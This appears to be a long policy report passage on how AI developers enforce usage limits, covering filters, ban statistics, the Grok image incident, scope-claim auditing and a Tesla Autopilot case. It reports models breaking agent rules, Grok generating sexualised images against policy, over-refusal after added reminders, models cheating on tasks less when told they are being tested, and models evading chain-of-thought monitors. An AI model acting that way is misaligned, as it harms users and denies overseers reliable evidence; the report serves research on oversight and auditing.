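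### What each safeguard has to go on

Many developers say they train their models to refuse what their usage policies forbid. Usually, people compare a model's answers, and the developer then trains the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. Klyman's survey of these policies gives the example of Meta's Llama 2, whose licence had bans corresponding to the risks Meta trained it to avoid, such as giving unqualified medical or legal advice. Training makes a forbidden answer less likely but does not rule it out.

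| Safeguard | Information it uses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The conversation | Who the user is and what they do with the answer |
| System instructions | The conversation and the product's stated job | The same, and the model may not follow them |
| Filters | Requests and answers | Consent, permission and purpose |
| Checks on tool calls | The action, the amount and the account | Harm done in words alone |
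| Account checks | Identity, location and past use | What a trusted customer does next |
| Bans | A record of violations | Harm before the ban, and a new account under another name |

Filters can detect known material more easily than new material. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material. Of these, 12,614 came from software that compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known abuse images, and 2,018 came from a classifier designed to detect new material. Nobody knows how much new material the classifier missed, so the two numbers do not show which method works better.

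Safeguards can also fail at what they are built to do. Researchers have bypassed the safeguards of even the most advanced models, sometimes within days of launch.

### Assistants with one job

A bank that wants a customer service chatbot can instruct a general-purpose model to answer questions about accounts and refuse everything else. *OffTopicEval* measures how well models follow such instructions. It covers 21 assistants, including a bank helper, a medical appointment scheduler and a personnel assistant. It tests 20 models with downloadable weights and six closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

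In English, each assistant received 50 questions within its job and 3,351 exam questions outside it. It also received the same exam questions disguised as part of the job. The table gives results for two of the downloadable models and all the closed models except GPT-4o mini.

| Model | Accepted its own job | Refused plain outside questions | Refused disguised ones | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
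| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% | 80 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 78 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 54 |

The score combines the acceptance rate *A* with the average of the two refusal rates, *R*:

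> score = 2AR / (A + R)

For GPT-5, *R* is 80.9, so the score is 2 × 99.05 × 80.9 / (99.05 + 80.9), or about 89. An assistant that accepted every request or refused every request would score 0.

Developers have since replaced these models, but the gap between large and small models from the same company still matters. A business paying for millions of customer conversations has a reason to choose the smaller, cheaper model, and in this test those models were much worse at staying within their assigned job.

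Failures were also more likely after an earlier failure. As a personnel assistant, Llama-3.3 at first refused 99.6% of undisguised out-of-scope questions, but only 53% immediately after it had accepted a disguised one.

The researchers then added a reminder after each user message, telling the model to return to its instructions. This raised Llama-3.3's score from 54 to 95. But with the same reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 43% of the questions it was supposed to answer, up from 3%. This is similar to an automated car repeatedly handing control back to the driver in conditions it was designed to handle.

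The exam questions are harmless, and a bank loses little if its chatbot answers one about astronomy. The researchers argue that an assistant that fails on obvious cases cannot be trusted with complicated rules. That is plausible, but they did not test it directly. The results also give little information about requests near the edge of an assistant's job, such as a customer asking the bank's chatbot whether to move savings into shares.

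### Limits in code

Software enforced the $50 limit on the shop's refund agent. Hong and colleagues measured how often agents break such rules when the rules appear only in the agents' instructions.

GPT-5, acting as a medical records assistant with two general tools for reading and writing data, broke at least one such rule in 39% of tasks. Replacing those with eight tools for specific jobs cut the share to 23%, even without an added check. When the simulated user was trying to make the agent break a rule, the share was 78% with the general tools and 62% with the specific ones.

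Checks in code blocked all of these violations, as they were designed to. The in-car assistant completed 72% of its tasks on the first attempt with the checks and 59% without them.

Some rules have to be reworded before software can enforce them. Under one airline policy, the agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks, and someone has to judge what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest a cruder rule that blocks the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Software can enforce this rule perfectly, but a customer who writes "I want my money back" would not get compensation. A carmaker faces much the same choice when it replaces "good visibility" with a number the car's sensors can measure.

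### Medical advice and disclaimers

Limits on use are harder to enforce in medicine, because the advice is the product and there may be no tool call to block. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested GPT-4 and Llama-3 on clinical scenarios and told them to stay within the FDA's criteria for decision support that does not count as a medical device. Roughly, such software had to let a clinician check the basis for a recommendation and could not direct urgent care. Both models still readily gave device-like advice.

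AI models now attach fewer warnings to medical advice. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put the same medical questions to successive generations of models and found disclaimers in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 models and about 1% from the 2025 models. The terms of service, which few patients read, are now the main place where the declared limit appears. The decline in disclaimers does not mean that the advice got worse, and many people skip standard warnings.

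In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space for health questions that can connect to medical records. The company said it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. By its count, more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness, and some of them were surely seeking a diagnosis.

### What people use the models for

OpenAI published a fuller account of ordinary use in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025). Software sorted a large sample of messages by topic, so no researcher had to read them. About 10% asked for tutoring or teaching, 5.7% concerned health, fitness, beauty or self-care, and 4.2% were about programming. By July 2025, about 700 million people used ChatGPT each week, and they sent about 2.5 billion messages a day.

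These figures show where a limit would affect many people, but a conversation about a topic such as health does not necessarily breach a limit. "What causes a rash?" and "Which cream should I put on my daughter's rash?" would both count as health, though only the second is a request for advice about a particular patient. The study also covers only consumer accounts, so it leaves out an employer that uses a business product to rank job candidates.

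In September 2025, Anthropic examined how businesses use Claude. Companies that had built Claude into their own software used it for automation in 77% of the sampled transcripts, mostly by handing over a whole task. That makes human review more important in fields where Anthropic's policy requires it, but the transcripts can't show whether the review took place because they end before it would begin.

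### Why most alarms can be false

Filters have to find rare breaches among a great many ordinary requests. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 breaks the policy, and that a filter catches 95% of breaches and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. These rates are invented, but they would describe a good filter. Out of a million requests:

- 100 break the policy, and the filter catches 95 of them.
- 999,900 do not, and the filter flags about 1,000 of them.

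The share of alarms that are correct is therefore

> 95 / (95 + 1,000) ≈ 0.087

or about 9%. Catching every breach would barely help, since 100 correct alarms out of 1,100 is still only 9%. Cutting the false alarms to 0.01% of innocent requests would raise the share to 49%.

The share of alarms that are correct also depends on who sends the requests. If 1 in 100 requests broke the policy, the same filter would be right in about 91% of its alarms. A developer's claim that a filter is "91% accurate" in this sense therefore depends as much on the particular group of users as on the filter.

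At ChatGPT's volume in mid-2025, this filter would raise about 2.7 million alarms a day and miss 12,500 breaches. If one person could review 500 alarms a day, the company would need almost 5,500 reviewers every day. The company could make the filter less sensitive to reduce the number of alarms, but it would then miss more breaches.

The harm from a false alarm therefore depends on how the developer responds. Blocking one answer wastes a little of an innocent user's time, which a developer may accept where a missed request could help someone make a weapon. Closing the account does much more harm. An innocent customer who sends 1,000 requests should expect one false alarm, so a developer that banned people at the first alarm would lose many of its regular customers.

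False alarms tend to recur on the same accounts, so several alarms on one account are weaker evidence of misuse than they would be if false alarms were random. A toxicologist asks about poisons every working day, and a security tester keeps asking how to break into systems. Vetting such customers separately, as Anthropic does for some cybersecurity and biology work, gives the provider information that no filter can extract from the text.

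### Eleven million banned accounts

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the company's latest count of banned accounts. The table compares it with the counts in Anthropic's February 2025 and August 2025 reports and its report on late 2025.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 |
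| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

Anthropic's account bans rose almost eightfold in half a year. Anthropic does not publish the total number of accounts or requests alongside its ban figures, so readers cannot tell whether misuse surged or enforcement became much stricter. If software created most of the banned accounts in bulk, 11.4 million bans might have affected very few real customers.

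The total also combines bans made for different reasons. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists repeated violations of the usage policy as one ground for a ban, along with opening an account from an unsupported location and breaking the terms of service. A student who uses Claude for homework but is banned for opening the account in an unsupported country counts the same as someone banned for trying to design a weapon.

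The total also excludes breaches that Anthropic never found. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a combination of automatic detection and user reports. Better detection can increase the number of bans even when misuse is falling.

The appeals are a little more informative. Users appealed about 3.5% of bans in both of the last two periods, but the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to 11%. Anthropic may have banned more users by mistake, reviewed appeals more generously or reversed a batch of bans with a single cause.

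The 42,000 reversals are 0.4% of all bans, but the error rate could be higher, because many people whom Anthropic wrongly banned may have given up or opened another account instead of appealing. The 11% reversal rate among appeals would probably be too high for all bans, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal.

Waymo reports crashes per mile, so outsiders can compare years even as its fleet grows. The nearest equivalent for frontier AI would be breaches per million requests, broken down by type. A developer would have to estimate that rate from a sample because its filters miss some breaches.

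### Grok in January 2026

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, openly did what the company's policy ruled out. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) banned the sexualisation of children and pornographic depictions of real people. In late December 2025, users of X, the social network xAI owns, began asking Grok's public account to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok posted the results where anyone could see them.

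Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported on 2 January that Grok had published images of minors in minimal clothing, in apparent breach of the policy. The images were later removed, and xAI did not respond to requests for comment.

Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. The New York Times used two AI models to sort 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. It estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

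The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the share at 65%. It also counted men and children, and its definition included people in underwear or swimwear. It found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000 images and from these estimated a total of more than 23,000. With only 101 cases, that estimate could be off by about a fifth in either direction through chance alone. Some of the images may not have been illegal, because the definition was so broad, but a ban on sexualising children had plainly failed.

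On 8 January X limited image creation to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of images, but the limit did not depend on whether the woman in a photograph had consented. Six days later X said it had "implemented technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). This restriction also applied to paying users. X also said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity.

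Conger and colleagues found that the Grok account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restriction did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where people could keep making sexual images in private.

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test in which nine reporters gave Grok prompts after the announcement of new curbs. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second, according to a summary by the security company Malwarebytes. The reporters wrote the prompts to resemble abuse, so these shares do not show how often Grok produces such images in ordinary use.

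A model usually cannot detect whether people have consented, but here the reporters told Grok that the people in the pictures had not. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts, so existing technology could enforce the limit. Like Tesla with Autopilot, xAI had stated a limit and had much of the information needed to apply it, but sold a product that operated outside it.

The policy was also vague about adults. A picture of a woman in a bikini is not obviously pornographic, so xAI could have argued that many of the images broke no explicit rule. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), the current version of the Grok policy, covers such images by banning "undressing or nudifying real persons". It took effect in August, seven months after the images spread.

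X could have noticed the danger earlier. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) points out that none of the three annual reports X had published mentioned Grok, and that one called the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it was either part of X or closely enough related to it. Otherwise a platform could leave its riskiest feature out of the assessment by treating it as a separate product.

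Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that Ofcom narrowed the case in October to X's duties on illegal content and had not yet made any provisional findings on them. The European Commission's investigation was also undecided in early December, when an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed the new ban more than enforcement of its existing rules.

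## How a scope claim could be audited

When a developer publishes only the number of accounts it has banned, outsiders cannot tell how often customers break its rules. An auditor could estimate that rate with the right records and a claim precise enough that those records could disprove it. Suppose a developer claims that its model is "not used for hiring decisions without human review".

### Making the claim testable

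To check a claim that a model is not used for unreviewed decisions, an auditor has to decide what each part of the claim covers and needs to know how often such decisions happen over a stated period. The claim becomes true once the developer publishes a rule against these decisions, if all it means is that the developer forbids them, but it is almost certainly false for a model with millions of users if it means that they never happen.

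| Part of the claim | Question for the auditor | A workable answer |
|---|---|---|
| "used for" | Does drafting a job advert count? | No. The model has to rank, score or screen individual applicants |
| "hiring decisions" | Does a shortlist count, or only the final offer? | Any step that ends someone's application |
| "without" | How late can the review come? | Before the employer acts on the model's output |
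| "human review" | Is a click on "approve" enough? | No. A qualified person has to open the application and have the authority to change the result |

The claim then becomes:

> From January to June, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the applications that customers assessed with the model were rejected without a qualified person first reviewing the decision.

The developer may want a looser limit, but both sides now know what evidence would refute the claim. The rewording doesn't fully capture Anthropic's requirement that a qualified person review "meaningfully", because no record shows how much thought a reviewer gave. A bored reviewer can open an application without reading it, much as Tesla drivers kept their hands on the wheel while looking elsewhere.

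### Choosing what to count

The developer holds transcripts of conversations with the model, while the employer knows who reviewed each application. A few breaches are visible in the transcripts alone, such as when an AI agent ranks 40 applicants and then emails rejections to 35 of them in the same session without anyone approving the emails. More often the transcript ends with the ranking, so the developer cannot tell from it whether anyone reviewed the applications.

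The result can depend on which conversations the auditor measures breaches against. Suppose customers had a billion conversations with the model in those six months. They used a million of them to assess job applicants, and half of that million broke the rule. Breaches would make up 0.05% of all conversations, so the developer could report a rate below 1 in 1,000 even though half of the hiring conversations broke the rule. The auditor should therefore measure breaches as a share of hiring conversations.

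Some conversations may also be missing from the records, because customers may use the model through another company's cloud service or have contracts under which the developer deletes their transcripts. The audit report has to state how much use the records leave out. The auditor should draw the sample at random from a complete index of the records, because a developer that picks the transcripts can pick those of its most careful customers.

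### What 3,000 clean conversations prove

Suppose the auditor reads *n* random conversations and finds no breach. If the true breach rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce one at least 5% of the time comes from

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

An auditor who finds no breaches in 3,000 conversations can use the statistical rule of three to state with 95% confidence that the breach rate is below about 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

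In a billion conversations, 0.1% is a million breaches. The example above has a million hiring conversations in total, so the clean sample would not rule out a breach in every one of them. The auditor would expect only three hiring conversations in the sample. Lowering the bound to 1,000 breaches in a billion would take three million clean conversations. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 125 people a year.

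Sampling only hiring conversations is much more efficient. If 3,000 of them contain no breaches, the upper bound on the breach rate is still 0.1%, but 0.1% of a million hiring conversations is 1,000 breaches. That bound is a thousand times tighter for the same amount of reading, although it covers only the hiring conversations that the auditor was able to find. A single breach in the sample would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, or 0.16%, and the auditor could no longer confirm a limit of 1 in 1,000.

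The rule also assumes that the conversations are independent. If the 3,000 come from 30 employers, and each employer's software handles every application the same way, the auditor has in effect made 30 observations and the bound is about 10%. A better sample would take a few conversations from each of many employers.

### When software does the scoring

Nobody can read a billion conversations to find the ones about hiring, so the auditor needs a classifier, and may use one to look for breaches too. Its sensitivity is the share of real breaches that it flags. Its specificity is the share of innocent conversations that it correctly leaves alone. The conversations it flags are a mixture of real breaches and false alarms:

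> flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

> true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that mark other models' answers. If a classifier flags 0.6% of conversations and has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.5%, then

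> true rate = (0.006 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.001 / 0.795 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. A million conversations would contain roughly 1,260 breaches. The classifier would flag about 1,010 of them, along with 4,990 innocent conversations. Most of the alarms are false, as with developers' own filters, but an auditor who only wants the rate can subtract the false alarms without finding out which ones they are.

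The estimated breach rate depends heavily on the classifier's specificity. It would be zero at a specificity of 99.4% and 0.25% at 99.6%. The auditor has to estimate the specificity by having people label a sample of conversations and comparing their labels with the classifier's.

Lee and colleagues also give a formula for the margin of error. Suppose the classifier has scored a million conversations, and people have labelled 2,000 innocent ones and 200 breaches to measure its errors. The 95% range for the true rate then runs from zero to about 0.5%. Scoring another million conversations would barely narrow it, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only 2,000 labelled innocent conversations. Measuring the specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 19,000.

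The labelled sample doesn't need to contain breaches in their natural proportion, which helps when breaches are rare. But the breaches in it have to be about as hard to detect as those in ordinary use. If the auditor collects only blatant examples, the classifier will seem more sensitive than it is and the corrected rate will be too low.

An auditor also can't safely reuse the measured error rates when the developer replaces its model. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had language models mark two other models' answers to biology exam questions. For one of these judges, the denominator of the correction was 0.38 on one model's answers but only 0.09 on the other's. Using one set of error rates for both models could even make the worse model look better, with high apparent confidence. In an audit, a developer might appear to have halved its breaches when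 its new model only writes in a different style.

### Checking what the employer did

The auditor needs access to employers' records to find out whether anyone reviewed the rankings, and the developer could require employers to give that access in its contracts. The auditor would compare the time of each rejection with the time a reviewer opened the application, and check who the reviewer was and whether that person could overrule the model.

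The auditor could also check how often reviewers change the result. If they accepted all of 5,000 rankings, they may have been approving them without reading them, though the rankings may also have been good. The auditor could test this by adding fictitious applicants with plainly wrong scores and counting how many of those scores the reviewers correct. The employer would have to agree beforehand and remove the fictitious applicants before they affected real applicants' chances.

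Employers that let an auditor in are probably more careful than those that refuse. If 40 of 100 sampled employers refuse, the results for the other 60 do not describe all customers, and the report should include the refusals. A useful conclusion might read:

> We approached 690 employers, and 90 refused. We checked five applications at each of the other 600 and found no unreviewed rejections. Among employers that took part, the rate of unreviewed rejections is below 0.1% if applications are independent, and below 0.5% if each employer treats all its applications alike.

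Developers' own reports often give less information. Fortune (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complained that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra did not even give the number of items in an internal test of how often the model makes things up. Without that number, a reader cannot work out how much chance might have affected the score.

### Tests against published rules

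A model has no records of use before its release, so an auditor has to write test conversations. These can show how the model responds to a recruiter who asks it to reject candidates automatically, but not what real recruiters do with its answers.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for how models should behave. Google's rules came from Sparrow, a 2022 research chatbot. The researchers split the three documents into 118 statements and used GPT-4.1 to write test prompts, keeping 20 per statement, or 2,360 in all. Another model then judged whether each answer complied with the rule.

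For the main result, a model from each developer judged whether that developer's models followed the developer's rules. The researchers considered this a minimum standard, since a developer's models should at least satisfy its own judge. Anthropic's models complied in 81.6% of cases, OpenAI's in 75.9% and Google's in 64%. Averaging the verdicts of judges from all three companies gave similar scores. GPT-4.1 scored below its average on some important rules, including those on political manipulation and on regulated advice, such as legal or medical.

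Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts that would produce a range of good and bad answers, and most real conversations are much easier, so the scores do not mean that Anthropic's models broke the rules in 18% of ordinary conversations. The scores are also not corrected for a judge's errors. Developers have since replaced these models.

The researchers blamed one of the judges' errors on both a rule's wording and the judges' narrow reading of it. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should try to prevent imminent harm, but also give only generic advice and disclaim expertise. When models explained how to perform CPR, the judges marked them as breaking the rule, although CPR might have saved the person's life. A hiring audit could make a similar error if it defined "review" as opening a file in one particular program. An employer whose managers discussed every candidate in a meeting would then fail.

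### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about oversight or feedback that lies outside the scenario it has been given. The company considers this reasoning harmless in itself but necessary for getting around some safeguards.

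OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to its highlights, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Mowshowitz concludes that, unless OpenAI changes course, people should assume future Astra models always know when they are being tested.

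That goes further than the finding, because a model can notice a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. A small experiment gives more direct evidence that behaviour can change. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. The author ran the experiment in a couple of days, tested the line on a single task, and calls the results very tentative.

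If an auditor had used only the version with the extra line, the estimate would have been about a fifth of the rate without it. More test runs would not have corrected this, because the rule of three bounds the breach rate only for the kind of conversation sampled. If the model can tell test conversations from real ones, 3,000 clean test conversations are weak evidence about real ones. Counting how often a model mentions being tested doesn't solve the problem either, because OpenAI warns that this reasoning may not stay visible in the chain of thought.

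OpenAI cautions in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that finding no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Basing tests on real work can make them more realistic. OpenAI, for example, tries to forecast misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment with traffic from its internal use of Codex, its coding agent. For hiring, an auditor could replay real requests from consenting employers, with the applicants' names changed.

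Sampling past conversations largely avoids the difficulty, because the auditor sees what the model did in real use. But those records exist only after release, when some applicants may already have missed out on jobs. An auditor therefore needs tests before release and samples afterwards, and should treat a large difference between their results as a finding in itself.

### Four levels of assurance

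*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for auditing frontier developers. Auditors would check developers' safety and security claims using confidential information, and compare each company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

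Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a test of one model can mislead. The developer might loosen a filter or connect a new tool after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm as part of an agent that carries out long chains of actions. A company may also protect its public service well but leave the model's weights easy to steal.

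The four proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions. A high level does not mean that the company is safe, since an auditor could be highly confident that its safeguards are poor. The costs and dates are rough estimates from January 2026, and the last two dates depended on companies and funders investing heavily.

| Level | Length and access | What it could miss | Cost | Feasible |
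|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of several model versions, some internal information | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; safety cases, decision records, staff interviews, partial access to models' internals | Sophisticated fraud; problems in systems outside the sample | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
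| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

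Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-1, an auditor of the hiring claim could read the policy and test the model's answers but would have to take the company's word for most of the rest. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat a sample of the developer's own tests, interview the staff who enforce the policy and confirm that customers are using the same model the auditor examined.

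Even an audit at AAL-4, the highest level, would not show whether the hiring claim is true. The proposal describes access to the developer's models, computers, documents and staff, but the evidence of human review is in employers' files. An auditor could rule out a secret training run and still not know whether a recruiter had opened an application. An audit of claims about customers' conduct therefore has to include the customers.

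### Safety cases for AI

From AAL-2 upwards, auditors would check the developer's safety cases. A safety case for the hiring claim would state the rate of unreviewed rejections and explain why readers should believe it. The argument might be that the classifier finds most hiring uses, that contracts require review, and that visits to employers show that review happens. Each step needs its own evidence, so an auditor can challenge the weakest one. For example, if the classifier's sensitivity had been measured only on English applications, the claim would be unsupported for Polish ones.

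OpenAI uses safety cases for its own models. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) describes monitorability, roughly how well someone can tell what a model is doing or about to do, as a core pillar of these cases. The paper also reports signs, from two imperfect measures, that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more capable. A safety case that relies on reading a model's reasoning could therefore weaken with each new model, even if its text stays the same.

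A safety case should name the changes that would make it invalid, such as a new model or a looser filter. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. They would review slow-moving matters such as company governance once or twice a year, examine releases and serious incidents as they occur, and monitor the fastest-changing systems continuously. Carmakers' duty to report incidents after approval has a similar purpose, but a frontier model can change far more often than a car. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

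### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have an accord with the White House on outside auditing. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports a deadline of 31 December for hiring the auditors, and dates in January for standards on controlling AI and for reviews by company boards.

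An auditor hired by the developer has a reason to keep the developer happy. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors under the accord. Desai's firm sells AI audits and could gain from stricter rules about who is qualified to do them, but the question is fair. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* expects AI auditors to act like financial accounting firms. Companies generally pay those firms too, and the arrangement has not always prevented scandals.

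Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. Standard terms would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor. They also propose an oversight body that could withdraw auditors' accreditation, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the developer would have to pay for the audit, perhaps out of a common fund.

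Stricter independence rules make qualified auditors harder to find, because few people understand frontier models well and many of them have worked for the developers. A long ban on moving between developers and auditors could leave auditors who are independent but easily misled. This matters less for a hiring audit, which mostly requires statistics, employment law and access to files. Plenty of people with no ties to AI companies can do that work.

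### Privacy and trade secrets

Hiring conversations contain CVs, salaries and sometimes health information, often about applicants who never agreed to let an AI developer or an auditor see them. Software can sort most of the transcripts without anyone reading them, as in OpenAI's study of how people use ChatGPT. But someone has to read the labelled sample for the auditor to know how often the software is wrong, and a precise estimate could require reading 19,000 conversations that involved no violation.

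The auditor can reduce the intrusion by removing names, working on the developer's premises and leaving with only totals. Employers could also ask applicants for consent, although people who consent may differ from those who refuse. An auditor who accepts less precision can read fewer conversations, which may be the better choice for a claim with lower stakes.

Developers also have reasons to limit what auditors see. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have stolen AI research from at least two frontier companies. If the exact settings of a misuse filter leaked, attackers would know how to avoid it. Companies preparing to merge already share secrets with small, separate teams under strict confidentiality agreements, and AI auditors could work the same way. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried secure hardware that protects both sides' information during a test, though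 only on small systems not in commercial use.

Auditors should also keep their tests secret from the developer, because a developer that can see the questions can train its next model to answer them. If a company withholds records without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can. Otherwise the company could call anything it didn't want to show a trade secret.

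### The paperwork objection

An auditor could accurately record that a developer has a clear policy, signed contracts and a well-designed review form, even while the developer's customers reject thousands of people without review. Audits of carmakers' safety management have the same weakness, which is why regulators also test the vehicles and collect reports from the road.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed audit system could overlook the harms that most affect people and protect AI companies more than the public. Brundage and colleagues also fear that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". Bad audits can also cause harm. For example, an employer that buys a hiring tool certified for use with human review may take the certificate as a reason to have its staff check the results less carefully.

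Reviewing paperwork still has some value. If a developer has no record of who investigates violations, it probably doesn't investigate them well, and an auditor can easily check whether that record exists. Interviews can also reveal that staff ignore a procedure that looks sound on paper. These checks find neglect more reliably than dishonesty, and neglect is probably more common.

An auditor would do better to measure something the developer doesn't control. In a hiring audit, that would be the share of fictitious bad rankings that reviewers correct at employers the auditor has chosen at random. A developer can perfect its written policy in the week before an audit, but it can't do much in that time to change how carefully recruiters at 600 other companies check rankings.

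## Who answers when a claim is false or use goes beyond it

An auditor can find that a company's claim is false, but someone else has to hold the company responsible. In the United States, that is usually an injured person who sues for damages or a government agency that challenges misleading marketing. Recalls, permit suspensions and SB 53's penalties can change what a company does, but they don't compensate anyone.

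A declared limit can help or hurt the company in court. The company cites the limit as a defence when a customer goes beyond it and someone is injured, but an agency cites the company's own words against it when the company has advertised more than the product can do.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car ran through a junction at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, as they stood beside the SUV.

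Angulo and Benavides's family argued that the car was defective because it lacked geofencing to stop McGee from using Autopilot on that road, a camera to check that he was watching the road, and better automatic braking to react to hazards outside the lane. They also argued that the name "Autopilot" misled people. The judge rejected Tesla's objection to jurors hearing Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot, according to Electrek (2026).

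In August 2025 the jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee. It valued the losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, meant to punish and deter. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla's appeal was still pending in August 2026.

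McGee's misuse did not excuse Tesla. Under one of Florida's tests for a defect, a product is defective if it is less safe than ordinary buyers would expect, either in its intended use or in another use that the maker could reasonably foresee. Tesla had good reason to foresee the misuse, because the NTSB had asked it in 2017 to confine Autopilot to suitable roads, and the Delray Beach crash had happened eight weeks before McGee's.

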